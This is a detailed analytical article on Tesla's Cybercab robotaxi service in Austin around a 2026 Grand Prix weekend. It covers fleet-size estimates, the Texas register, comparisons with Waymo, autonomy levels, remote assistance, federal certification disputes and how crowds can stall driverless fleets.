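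Other things would also have raised the number of sightings. Tesla had extended its hours during October, so the cars were on the streets for longer. The Texas Longhorns' football game gave people another reason to book a taxi and put more potential observers on the pavements. The race probably also made enthusiasts keener to look for the cars, because they knew other people would share their pictures. If twice as many people watch for the same number of hours, they can log far more sightings even if Tesla adds no cars.

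A fair comparison would divide the sightings by the number of cars in service and the hours volunteers spent watching, and use another Saturday with a home football game as the baseline. None of those figures is public. The fleet was growing so fast that an ordinary Saturday in late October would probably have set a record too.

The total is also weak evidence of how many cars were on the road. Volunteers would have seen each Cybercab about six times on average if 200 were out, or about 2.7 times if all 463 were. Both averages are quite plausible for a conspicuous gold car that drives around a city all day.

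### Estimating the fleet from repeat sightings

A count of different plates would narrow down the number of cars on the road considerably. If every car had been equally easy to spot and 200 were out, 1,250 sightings would have covered practically all of them, and the volunteers would have recorded about 200 plates. With 463 cars out, they would have recorded about 432 and missed the other 31.

Volunteers could do better still with two lists of plates. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For cars, the plate does the job of the mark. If n₁ is the number of different cars on the first list, n₂ the number on the second and m the number that appear on both, the total number of cars, N, is roughly:

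N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose volunteers record 120 different Cybercabs on Saturday and 100 on Sunday, and 40 are on both lists. Saturday's list therefore includes 40% of the cars recorded on Sunday. If it also includes 40% of all the cars on the road, the total is 120 divided by 0.4, or 300. The two lists contain 180 different cars between them, which would leave another 120 that nobody recorded.

With lists this short, chance alone could easily put the estimate anywhere from about 240 to 360. The method also assumes that every car is equally likely to appear on each list, but a Cybercab that spends its days downtown is much easier to find than one in a quiet suburb. The same downtown cars then turn up on both lists, which makes m too large and the estimate too low. Misread plates raise the estimate, because a car with a wrong digit looks like a new one. Cars that Tesla puts on the road between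 the two days also raise it, and in October Tesla was adding dozens of them.

Even a careful estimate would cover all the Cybercabs on the streets, including any on test drives, and would leave out cars in storage. It would still be much closer to the number of cars in service than a total of sightings. Volunteers who recorded plates on both days of the weekend could calculate it in a few minutes.

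### The Texas register

Anyone can look up a company in the state's list on the Department of Motor Vehicles' website, where Tesla's cars appear under the name Tesla Robotaxi, LLC. According to Teslarati, the vehicle identification numbers of the Cybercabs begin with 5YJA and those of the Model Ys with 7SAYG, so people can count each model separately. Enthusiasts run programs that copy the database and check it for changes, so news of additional cars spreads within hours. On 31 August, Teslarati reported seven Cybercabs, then updated its article the same day because Tesla had added another 38.

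The following totals come from news reports about the register. A dash means that the reports do not give the number.

| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | Tesla Model Ys | All Teslas | All Waymos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 0 | 42 | 42 | 577 |
| 31 August | 45 | 269 | 314 | – |
| 2 October | 158 | – | – | – |
| Race weekend | 463 | 507 | 970 | – |
| 10 November | 573 | 729 | 1,302 | 1,297 |
| 17 November | 773 | 734 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
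| 26 November | 1,107 | – | – | – |

The number of registered Cybercabs increased more than tenfold between the end of August and the race weekend, and more than doubled again in the month after. But the register grows unevenly because Tesla adds cars in batches. The last update before Rockweew's article added 32 vehicles, all Cybercabs. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the total then stayed at 573 from late October until 17 November, when Tesla added 200 Cybercabs in one afternoon. Tesla probably built those 200 cars over a longer period. The dates show when Tesla did the paperwork, which could be before or after the cars were ready for passengers.

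The register is also statewide and doesn't show where a car operates. This matters less for the Cybercab because the public could ride in one only in Austin on the race weekend, but some of the 463 registered cars may already have been elsewhere. In mid-November, before Cybercab rides began in Dallas, a video showed more than 50 of the cars in a parking lot there and more on a nearby transporter.

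Texas requires a company to register its automated vehicles before they can carry paying passengers, so the 463 registered Cybercabs are an upper limit on the number in service at the Grand Prix. The register doesn't show a lower limit, because a car can be registered but still waiting for cleaning equipment, a charging space or permission from Tesla's engineers to take passengers.

By late November, the volunteers' records had fallen well behind the register. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that riders had logged 518 individual cars, fewer than half of those registered. But Tesla had registered 285 of the 1,107 on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, three days before Hale's article, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). The gap is therefore not good evidence that Tesla was keeping the rest off the road. The 518 cars equal 63%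 of the register without that batch and 90% of the 573 cars on it at the start of November, although some of the cars the riders found were probably newer.

The riders' total of 518 counts cars that people have seen, and a Cybercab normally stays on the list even if Tesla takes it out of service after a crash or sends it back to the factory. So the total can be lower than the number of cars that have ever worked and higher than the number working on a particular day.

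### How many Cybercabs were in service

Before the Cybercab's launch, The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* noted that Tesla published no fleet numbers. In October, the company said that more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin, according to IT之家. The register listed 158 on 2 October, so the statement must refer to a later date in the month.

This is the best available figure for the race weekend. If "operating" meant taking passengers, Tesla had between 300 and 463 Cybercabs in service, and volunteers saw each of them about three or four times on Saturday. But Tesla may have counted every car that was available at some point during a week, and it had a reason to choose the most generous definition because it was trying to show investors how fast it was growing. In that case, fewer cars would have been out at any one moment. Cars also have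 to stop taking passengers to charge and be cleaned.

RobotaxiTracker has tried to estimate the number of active cars without Tesla's help, using the waiting times in the app. Its program checks the waiting time at fixed points around the city. A wait of three minutes at one point means that a car is probably close by, and the same car can't also be three minutes away from a point on the other side of Austin. The program uses these waits to calculate the smallest number of cars that could serve all the points and the largest number of points that would each need a separate car. It then takes the geometric mean of the two numbers, so bounds of 10 and 40, for example, would give an estimate of 20.

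The method would work badly during a Grand Prix. Waits get longer when cars are busy, and a longer wait is compatible with a car that is farther away. The program then needs fewer cars to account for the waits, so it can produce a lower estimate for a busy fleet than for an idle one. If the app reports high demand instead of a waiting time, the program leaves that point out of the estimate. The site describes the result as the minimum number of active vehicles, which would be the right way to read a race-day estimate.

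The counts were hard to compare even when the fleet was tiny. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) reports that in May, when Tesla had 42 vehicles on the register, RobotaxiTracker found only 20 driving unsupervised. That count was of cars in recent use, while the November count, which came to about half of the Cybercabs, included every one that riders had ever logged. The similar proportions are probably a coincidence, so they don't establish that about half of Tesla's registered cars are usually in service. That proportion would give about 230 Cybercabs for the race weekend, well below the figure Tesla gave.

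### Tesla's fleet and Waymo's

In May, Waymo had almost 14 times as many vehicles on the Texas register as Tesla. Avride, a smaller driverless-car company, had 317, also far more than Tesla. Tesla was still behind Waymo on the race weekend. Tesla first took the lead on 10 November, by five vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Overtakes Waymo In Texas Robotaxi Fleet Size* (2026). Waymo soon regained first place, but the batch of 200 Cybercabs on 17 November put Tesla ahead again, by 186 vehicles.

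A single filing can change which company has the larger fleet, so the lead is weak evidence of which one carries more people. The cars also differ in size. Waymo's 1,321 vehicles were 874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 Ojai minivans, while just over half of Tesla's were two-seaters. Tesla had the larger fleet on 17 November, but Waymo had room for 5,284 passengers and Tesla for 4,482, counting four for every Waymo and Model Y and two for every Cybercab.

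Distance driven measures activity better, because a car in storage adds no miles. Just before the Grand Prix, people on X shared a chart in which Tesla had overtaken Waymo in Austin, with 438,000 driverless miles a week against 406,000. Rockweew repeated the comparison in the article about the race. Musk replied "It was never a real contest" when a user named Jason Scharf suggested that the battle for Austin might already be over.

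*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) traced the chart to RobotaxiTracker. The site had once used a model to estimate Tesla's mileage from the few totals that Tesla had announced, such as 250,000 paid miles by 22 October 2025 and 650,000 by 28 January 2026. The model divided the miles between announcements among the days according to how many cars volunteers had recently seen. The October chart instead used the companies' own figures, which Tesla publishes in a weekly safety report and Waymo in a quarterly one.

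Musk compared mileage from different periods. Tesla's 438,000 miles are for the week ending 18 October, its best up to then and 30% above the week before. Waymo's 406,000 is a weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its data about three months after each quarter ends. Waymo would have needed to increase its Austin mileage by only 8% to still be ahead in mid-October. Its Texas fleet more than doubled between late May and 10 November, and although many of the added cars may have gone to other cities, an 8% rise in Austin seems likely.

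Tesla's announced totals average fewer than 29,000 miles a week from October 2025 to January 2026, mostly with a safety monitor in the car. By mid-October 2026, Tesla was driving about 15 times as far each week in Austin without a monitor.

Outside Austin, Waymo was far ahead. Lambert puts Waymo's national average for the spring at 3.9 million miles a week, about seven times the 558,000 Tesla drove in its best week. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area than Tesla did in all its cities combined. Tesla later announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June.

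The week behind the 438,000-mile figure ended five days before Formula 1 practice began, so it includes no race traffic, but it gives a rough idea of how many Teslas were working in Austin just before the race. The total averages about 62,600 miles a day. With 100 cars, each would have had to drive 626 miles a day, more than twice a Cybercab's range, in a service that closed overnight. With 300 cars, the average would have been 209 miles, which is a long day in city traffic but possible, and with 500 it would have been 125. Tesla therefore probably had several hundred cars, including both Model Ys and Cybercabs, working in the city that week, which fits its statement about the Cybercabs reasonably well.

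## What driverless means in a car without a steering wheel

"Driverless" can mean several things when applied to a taxi. It can mean that the driver's seat is empty, even if a safety monitor sits beside it, as Tesla's did. It can also mean that there is no safety monitor in the car, or that the car runs without help from remote staff. In the strictest sense, a driverless taxi handles every situation in its service area by itself, so nobody ever has to come out and rescue it.

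Defining "driverless" as having an empty driver's seat is meaningless for a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. This is the problem with the volunteers' figure of 93%. The other three senses of "driverless" apply to a Cybercab as they do to any other car.

### Where the Cybercab and the Model Y stand

The usual scale for automated driving comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the software steers and brakes, but a human driver constantly supervises it. At Level 4 the software does all the driving within set conditions, which can include particular roads, hours or weather. If it fails or meets something it can't handle, it must bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a person to take over. A Level 5 car isn't limited to particular conditions.

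Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) describes the Cybercab as an SAE Level 4 vehicle. This fits the October service, which ran within a mapped area, had a closing time and probably didn't use highways.

The Model Y is harder to classify because the level depends on the system in use, not the car. A private owner's Model Y with Full Self-Driving is at Level 2. *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day* (Mathews, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Tesla told a Californian regulator that the software in its robotaxi tests there was also Level 2. But a Model Y that carries passengers around Austin with no employee on board can't rely on anyone in the car to take over. Unless a person is continuously supervising it remotely, it is operating at Level 4.

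| Sense of "driverless" | Cybercab in public service | Model Y without a safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the driver's seat | Has no driver's seat | Yes |
| No employee on board to supervise | Yes | Yes |
| No help from remote staff | No | No |
| Copes alone with everything in its service area | No | No |

Level 4 is a weaker claim than it sounds. As Mathews noted, companies assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do. The level also doesn't measure how well the car drives. A taxi that stopped driving and parked safely at every traffic cone would still be Level 4, even though it would be useless at a Grand Prix.

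Level 4 also does not rule out remote help. SAE distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the software information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes in real time. If a Tesla employee approves a route around an obstacle and the car then drives it, the software is still the driver. If the employee remotely steers the car around the obstacle, the employee is the driver during that maneuver.

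### When a Cybercab cannot go on

Suppose a Cybercab leaving the circuit reaches a point where its lane is closed and a police officer is waving cars across the grass, and the software can't find a safe path. The car first has to stop, preferably at the side of the road, but it may have to stop in its lane if traffic surrounds it.

When an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on follows a Cybercab, the car is supposed to park at the first safe place and try not to block private driveways, according to a Tesla document quoted by The Autopian. On a highway, it first moves to the rightmost lane and may take some time to find a safe place to stop.

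Once the car has stopped, its connection to Robotaxi Support matters most. Staff can talk to passengers through the cabin's microphone and speakers, and may look through the cabin camera during the conversation. They can also speak to people outside through speakers in the pillars behind the doors. Tesla says in its rider guide that the car sends audio linked to a passenger's account only when the passenger asks for support or the car detects a safety event. An operator may then review a short recording of what happened.

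Besides talking, remote staff can unlock and open the doors, open the hood, release a charging cable and immobilise the car. They can also move it. In filings quoted by Teslarati, Tesla said this lets it shift a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to recover it. Teslarati describes the approved use as repositioning cars in awkward places. The steering wheels in Tesla's control room may be for this purpose.

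All this depends on a data connection, and if a stuck car loses it, someone has to walk up to the car. Tens of thousands of phones were probably using the mobile network around the track on Sunday afternoon.

The passenger can ask the car to stop but can't drive it. Normally, the passenger touches "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, and the car looks for a safe place at the roadside. An emergency STOP button on the ceiling, between the lights, requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and calls Robotaxi Support. If the passenger is in imminent danger or the car doesn't respond to the request, the passenger can pull the door lever all the way up to release the door mechanically. The Cybercab should then stop in its lane, though it may pull over instead if it is travelling fast. Tesla warns that misusing these methods could injure or kill someone.

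None of these controls would get a stuck car moving again. A passenger whose Cybercab had stopped across the exit road could call for help, wait or get out and walk.

### How police and firefighters move one

Emergency crews may need to hold a Cybercab still or get it out of the way. To hold it still, they call a Tesla support line and ask Tesla to immobilise it. They then "cage" the car by placing objects that its cameras can see in front of it, behind it and on both sides, and chock the wheels. If nobody at Tesla answers, they should cage the car before they touch it.

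Opening a door or unbuckling a passenger's seat belt should also make the Cybercab leave autonomous mode and park. Tesla recommends keeping the door open so that the car doesn't start driving again. Crews can disable the car completely by cutting a cable called the First Responder Loop. Cutting it confines the high voltage to the battery pack.

That cable is under the hood. While the car has power, crews have to ask Tesla to open the hood remotely, and if Tesla can't, it sends a team. If the car's low-voltage power is dead, crews can release the hood with a 48-volt supply, but not with the common 12-volt kind. They can also reach a second loop behind the right-hand seat by cutting through the interior trim.

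A police officer or firefighter who needs to move a working Cybercab can ask Tesla for control of it. The responder must be in uniform and show identification to a camera on the pillar behind the door. A Tesla representative then checks the identification and grants access to the car's own controls, according to the Cybercab plan quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*. Because the car has no wheel or pedals, those controls are presumably on the touchscreen, which may not work after a crash.

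If the controls don't work, people may have to push the car. Gizmodo highlighted the instructions for this, which include turning the front wheels by hand. In the car's rescue sheet, Tesla tells crews to make sure the car is in neutral first and to tow it only on a flatbed truck, because its driven wheels must not roll along the road.

These procedures are workable for a fire crew at a crash. They look slow for an officer with a thousand cars behind one stopped taxi, who would have to make a phone call and show a badge to a camera before moving it. A human driver could move it in seconds. A parking attendant working for the circuit probably could not get control of the car at all.

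### What Tesla has not disclosed

Tesla's guides show what its remote staff can do, but Tesla does not appear to have published how often they do it. Outsiders would need to know how many cars each employee looks after, how many requests for help a car sends per thousand miles, and how often staff steer a car instead of advising it. They would also need to know whether staff watch the cars continuously or only respond to requests, because continuous supervision by a person who can stop the car would be much like having a safety monitor in another building.

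On race weekend, a spectator would not have seen any difference between a car that needed help five times on the way home and one that needed no help.

Regulators may know more. In May 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, asked Tesla about the automated system it was developing for Austin, in *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025). In July NHTSA also asked for details of the service, including fleet size. Bloomberg Government reported in *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) that Tesla answered in meetings and requested confidentiality, and that there was no public version of its answer.

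### What Texas requires and what Austin can't

Texas lets a company run a car with nobody on board. A 2017 state law requires such a car to be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device and insurance, and comply with federal safety standards. For traffic offences, the law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator, even when the car is empty.

Since 28 May 2026, a second law, passed in 2025, has required companies to have authorisation from the Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. To get it, a company must declare in writing that its cars meet the legal requirements and can stop safely if the system fails, and must give the state police a plan for emergency crews. The department relies on the company's declaration and does not give each car a driving test. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation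 if the cars endanger the public.

The 2017 law also bars cities from regulating automated driving. Austin ran into this limit before Tesla's first rides. In May 2025 its transportation and fire departments were still waiting for Tesla's guides for emergency crews. A city spokesman told Mathews that Austin could not require the guides before the launch. Companies such as Waymo and Zoox normally supplied them well in advance.

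Tesla did cooperate in other ways. It drove one of its cars alongside emergency vehicles on a closed street for the city's working group on automated vehicles. Andre Jordan of the Austin Fire Department told Mathews that Tesla had made four changes to its launch plans that reassured the department, but he would not say what they were. By April 2026 Tesla had reached version 1.3 of its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which the state police host on their website. Austin could only ask for this document in 2025, but the new rules made it a condition of doing business in Texas.

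On race weekend, Austin could not require a separate permit for the Cybercab, limit the number of cars Tesla sent, insist on a safety monitor or make Tesla report its waiting times. This is one reason so many of the figures from the weekend are missing. Local authorities kept their ordinary powers over traffic, so police could close a road to everybody, direct cars to another exit and act against a taxi that stopped illegally. The circuit, as the owner of its land, could decide where taxis entered and waited.

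### Federal standards written for human drivers

The federal government regulates how a car is built but does not approve new models before they go on sale. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets all the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards that applied to it on the day it was made, and NHTSA can check afterwards. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if reasonable care would have shown it to be false or misleading.

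Many of these standards assume that somebody is driving. Standard 135, for example, requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control." Others deal with mirrors and with turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. The Cybercab has no brake pedal, side mirrors or steering wheel.

NHTSA wants to change the standards. In March 2026 it proposed changing the rules on wipers and defrosting and no longer requiring cars without manual controls to display their gear. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) and a companion proposal describe these changes. In June NHTSA began work on removing the brake-pedal requirement for cars that a human will never drive. Those cars would still have to stop within the same distance, as NHTSA explained in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for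 AVs*.

The brake-pedal change was not law in July or when the Cybercab entered service. Gear Live (2026) noted in September that NHTSA had not finalised it. When NHTSA announced its review of the Cybercab, it said it had begun eight such changes and hoped to finish them in the coming months, but that the existing standards remained in force until then. Even a final rule might not help the first cars, because a certificate refers to the standards in force on the date of manufacture.

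In 2022, NHTSA adapted the standards for protecting people in a crash to cars without a steering wheel, but it did not change the rule about the foot brake. Some reports describe a broader change. Burnett (2026), for example, wrote in *The Tesla Cybercab is taking paid rides in Texas* that NHTSA removed the requirement for human controls that year.

### The limit of 2,500 cars

A company whose car doesn't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla instead certified the Cybercab as an ordinary compliant car. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reported in April that drone footage showed compliance stickers on cars at the factory. Tesla makes this certification itself, so the stickers don't show that NHTSA agrees.

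Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes as long as its certificate stands. CBT News' *Tesla launches Cybercabs in Austin, NHTSA takes notice* says that federal caps limit the Cybercab's growth rate, but those caps would apply only if Tesla needed an exemption.

The cap would not have limited the fleet at the Grand Prix, because Texas had only 463 registered Cybercabs. It matters more for Tesla's plans. The company registered more than 500 Cybercabs in Texas in November alone, and at that rate it would use up a year's allowance in about five months. An exemption also takes time to obtain, and the regulator can attach conditions.

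Zoox has tried both approaches. It first certified that its own robotaxi, which also has no steering wheel, met the standards, and NHTSA investigated. In August 2025 NHTSA closed the case with an exemption for demonstration rides, and Zoox agreed to withdraw that claim. A year later Zoox won an exemption for commercial service, subject to the cap.

### The argument over Tesla's certificate

Tesla has not made its legal argument public, but it probably depends on the word "applicable". Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets all applicable standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the review. If a rule about foot controls exists so that a human driver can brake, it arguably doesn't apply to a car that never has a human driver. In practice, a brake pedal in a Cybercab would make nobody safer and might tempt a passenger to press it.

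Critics reply that the standard contains no exception for driverless cars and that a manufacturer can't create one by deciding that a rule doesn't apply to its car. If manufacturers could do that, they would have little reason to ask for exemptions. In *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Lambert (2026) thinks the agency suspects that Tesla can't defend its certificate.

Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, said in an earlier agency statement that the standards "were written for vehicles with human drivers" and needed updating. Tesla could cite the first point in support of its reading, but the need for an update suggests that the old requirements still bind a car with no driver. Simshauser also later signed the order demanding that Tesla justify its certificate. The critics seem to have the better case on the wording of the brake standard. Tesla has a stronger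 case for changing the rule, which NHTSA already intends to do.

The temporary driver controls in some early Cybercabs may give Tesla another defence. NHTSA wrote only that the cars lack "permanently attached" controls, so perhaps Tesla certified the car with a removable wheel and pedals. That could help Tesla show that the car met the standards, but removing the controls could create another legal problem. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) points out that federal law restricts manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

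Whoever wins, the result will not establish whether the Cybercab drives well. When NHTSA considered Zoox's exemption, it assessed the vehicle's performance, such as how quickly it could stop, but not the overall safety of the self-driving software. Rob Grant, a former executive at the driverless-car company Cruise, told Axios that this would help Tesla certify its camera-only cars (*Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, 2026). NHTSA handles bad driving separately, through its powers over safety defects. On 9 October it opened a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools and offers three videos as evidence. Opening the petition did not mean that NHTSA accepted the claim.

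Nobody outside Tesla had to approve the Cybercab's driving before the public rode in it. Texas accepted the company's statement, and the federal certificate covers equipment. Both governments can intervene if something goes wrong.

### The review up to December 2026

NHTSA announced its review on 4 September, the day after the launch. It estimated that the review covered 1,000 Cybercabs, far more than Texas had registered by then. The review did not require Tesla to stop. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) said both sides wanted fewer barriers to driverless cars but perhaps disagreed about how quickly Tesla could get there.

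On 10 September the agency issued a Special Order, a legal demand with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. In one, the agency asked which standards Tesla thinks don't apply to a car without a driver. Lambert put the maximum penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully at $139 million. The answers were due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and the agency gave it until 30 October.

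The Grand Prix fell five days before Tesla's answers were due. Every Cybercab that carried a spectator operated under a certificate that the regulator was still questioning. The inquiry didn't make the rides illegal, since the certificate remained in effect, but it would be wrong to describe the car as federally approved.

Tesla responded, Rivers reported on 6 November, but its public filing consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." The public therefore can't read the reasoning Tesla gave NHTSA. By early December the agency had apparently announced no decision, and Tesla had continued to add cars. If NHTSA rejects the certificate, Tesla might have to seek an exemption, as Zoox did, and would then face the same 2,500-car limit. Rejection could also cause legal problems in Texas, where driverless cars must comply with federal standards to operate.

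## Whether the weekend was a stress test

Teslarati called the Grand Prix the Cybercabs' "biggest public stress test yet" in the opening sentence of a report that AutoSpies reposted the day after the race. Tesla does not seem to have used the phrase. Also on the day after the race, Rockweew concluded that the event had shown the service could already handle high demand. That is a stronger claim, because calling the race a stress test does not imply that the service passed.

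Neither article spells out its reasoning, but the conclusion needs an argument something like this:

1. Demand for Robotaxis was the highest the fleet had ever met.
2. The fleet met that demand.
3. Nothing serious went wrong.
4. Therefore the service copes with crowds.

There is fairly good evidence that nothing serious went wrong, but much less for the claims about demand. Even if all these claims are true, Waymo's record in San Francisco is a reason to doubt that the weekend was a stress test.

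### What a stress test needs

The US Federal Reserve's stress tests of large banks are a useful model. The Fed describes an imaginary recession, with figures for measures such as unemployment and house prices, and calculates how much money each bank would lose in it. It then compares the capital each bank would have left with a minimum fixed in advance. It publishes how bad the imaginary recession was, what it measured and which banks fell short.

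A taxi company could do much the same at a motor race. The load would be the number of ride requests per hour near the track and the speed of traffic. Before the weekend, the company would name its measures, such as the share of requests that end in a completed ride and the number of cars that stop in a lane for more than two minutes. It would also set a pass mark, perhaps that nine out of ten passengers board within half an hour of booking. Afterwards, it would publish the results, good or bad.

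The measures have to be set before the event because a company can nearly always find a flattering figure afterward. It can announce the number of rides if waits were long, or the average wait of those who stayed if many people gave up and called an Uber.

Tesla did not publish the load during the Grand Prix, what it measured, what would have counted as a pass, or the results. A company with many cars on the road can measure load without much difficulty, as Uber did on 4 July 2026, when traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco seized up on the night of a fireworks show. Uber's threshold for gridlock is 10 miles per hour, and at 9 p.m. 66% of its drivers in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, were going no faster than that. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber called this twice as bad as the Saturday of Fleet Week,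 the city's October naval festival, the year before. Uber competes with Waymo and was blaming it for the jam, but it did give a speed threshold and a comparison with another busy day, which the reports from Austin lack.

### Whether demand was high and Tesla met it

The Grand Prix may well have been the biggest event Cybercabs had served, since they had carried the public for only seven weeks. But Austin City Limits, a large music festival near downtown, could have strained the fleet more. It usually takes place over two weekends in early October, and the number of registered Cybercabs had almost tripled since 2 October. If the same proportion was in service on both dates, about a third as many requests would have put the same load on each car at the start of the month.

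A simple ratio describes the load on the booking system:

load = requests per hour ÷ rides the fleet can complete per hour

Suppose 100 cars can each complete one ride an hour. With 30 requests an hour, the load is 0.3 and about 70 cars are idle. With 150 requests an hour, the load is 1.5 and the queue grows by 50 requests an hour. Ben Steindl's photograph of a long line of Robotaxis near the track could have been taken at either load.

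Heavy demand also doesn't make the driving harder once every car has a passenger. Further requests only lengthen the wait, and the app can turn people away or raise the fare. The difficulty of the driving depends on traffic, road closures and pedestrians, all of which even a single Cybercab at the gates would face. The weekend could therefore have tested Tesla's driving software severely without putting much strain on its booking system.

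The only evidence that Tesla met the demand is one satisfied passenger and a post saying that people were requesting Cybercabs. The claims that demand was very high and that Tesla met it are also hard to reconcile. Even if every Cybercab in Texas had been used and was full on every trip, they could have taken only about 2% of the race-day crowd home in three hours. If Tesla promptly gave a ride to everyone who wanted one, very few spectators wanted one.

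### The case for Tesla

Tesla's supporters could fairly answer that a real crowd tests things no rehearsal can. On a closed course, engineers decide where the cones go and when colleagues step into the road, so they mostly test problems they have already thought of. They are less likely to think of three friends trying to squeeze into a two-seater, or a steward waving a taxi into a field. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting new situations they had no script for. If that still happens to the company with the most experience, Tesla has little choice but to learn on public roads too. Tesla has its own records of the weekend, and its engineers may have learned a great deal from them.

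Supporters could also point out that people film large failures. The San Francisco fireworks were on a Saturday night, and by Monday morning ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) described videos of Waymos stopped in two parts of the Presidio and of another driving over a lit firework with passengers inside. A Formula 1 crowd has at least as many phones, and no similar videos have surfaced from Austin.

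A lack of news coverage is stronger evidence against a large failure than against a small one. To illustrate with made-up but reasonable numbers, suppose someone had put the chance of a large Robotaxi jam at 20% before the race, and the chance that a video of such a jam would reach the news at 95%. When no video appears, the chance that there was a jam falls to about 1%. A smaller failure, such as one car stopping for five minutes, might have a 50% chance beforehand and only a 20% chance of reaching the news. The lack of coverage then lowers its probability only to 44%.

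The lack of videos is strong evidence against a large jam but very weak evidence against small failures. Avoiding a large jam would also be less of an achievement if few cars were at the track, since a service that sent 20 cars could hardly have caused a jam of 50.

### How a crowd can stop a robotaxi service

A single problem can stop dozens of one company's robotaxis at once, because they share software, remote staff and often mobile networks. Human drivers mostly have problems one at a time and for separate reasons.

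The mobile network is a weak point, because a stuck car needs it to get help from remote staff. Many people in the Presidio said they lost phone service on 4 July. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied driverless cars for more than 20 years, told ABC7 San Francisco that lost communications are only part of the problem, because a company with a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

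Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, according to *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. That is about one operator for every 43 cars, before allowing for shifts. The ratio may be adequate on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once, but a crowd can cause many cars to need help at the same time.

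Event organisers also close some roads, reverse the lanes on others and put police officers at junctions, and a car's map may not include changes made that morning. An officer may wave traffic through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road. The software has to recognise the officer, work out which vehicle the gesture is for and then do something it would normally treat as illegal. When the right action is unclear, the cautious choice is to stop, but if only one lane is open, a stopped car holds up everyone behind it.

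People on foot can hold a car in place just as well. A careful car waits for a gap long enough to drive through, and gaps become rare very quickly as a crowd thickens. If people cross at random at an average rate of q per second, and the car needs a gap of t seconds, its average wait in seconds is:

average wait = (e^(qt) − 1 − qt) / q

If the car needs a six-second gap between pedestrians, it waits about four seconds when 10 people cross each minute, about half a minute when 30 do, and more than six and a half minutes when 60 do. Real crowds bunch together, which leaves longer gaps, and stewards can hold people back. A human driver would also creep forward until somebody gave way. Engineers can program a car to do this, but they have good reason to be wary of letting a driverless car nudge through pedestrians.

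Crowds can also block the places where taxis stop. On 4 July, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Taxis that can't get into a full pick-up area wait in the road and make it harder for the taxis inside to leave.

Some Waymos ran out of battery in traffic that night. A Cybercab that starts with a reasonable charge is less likely to do so. If its computer and air conditioning drew 3 kW, a three-hour jam would use 9 kWh, less than a fifth of its 48 kWh battery. A car near the end of a long shift could still run out, and with no driver to push it aside, it would stay there until someone came.

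### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. That is about half of the roughly 3,000 vehicles Waymo had nationwide in March, so some cars may have stalled more than once and been counted each time.

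There was no special event that night, but the power cut confronted a whole fleet with an unusual problem at once, as a crowd can. If each of 1,500 stalls needed three minutes of a remote operator's attention, all 70 operators working together would take 64 minutes to deal with them, and a shift of 23 would take more than three hours. Meanwhile, the stationary cars would cause new jams for the others.

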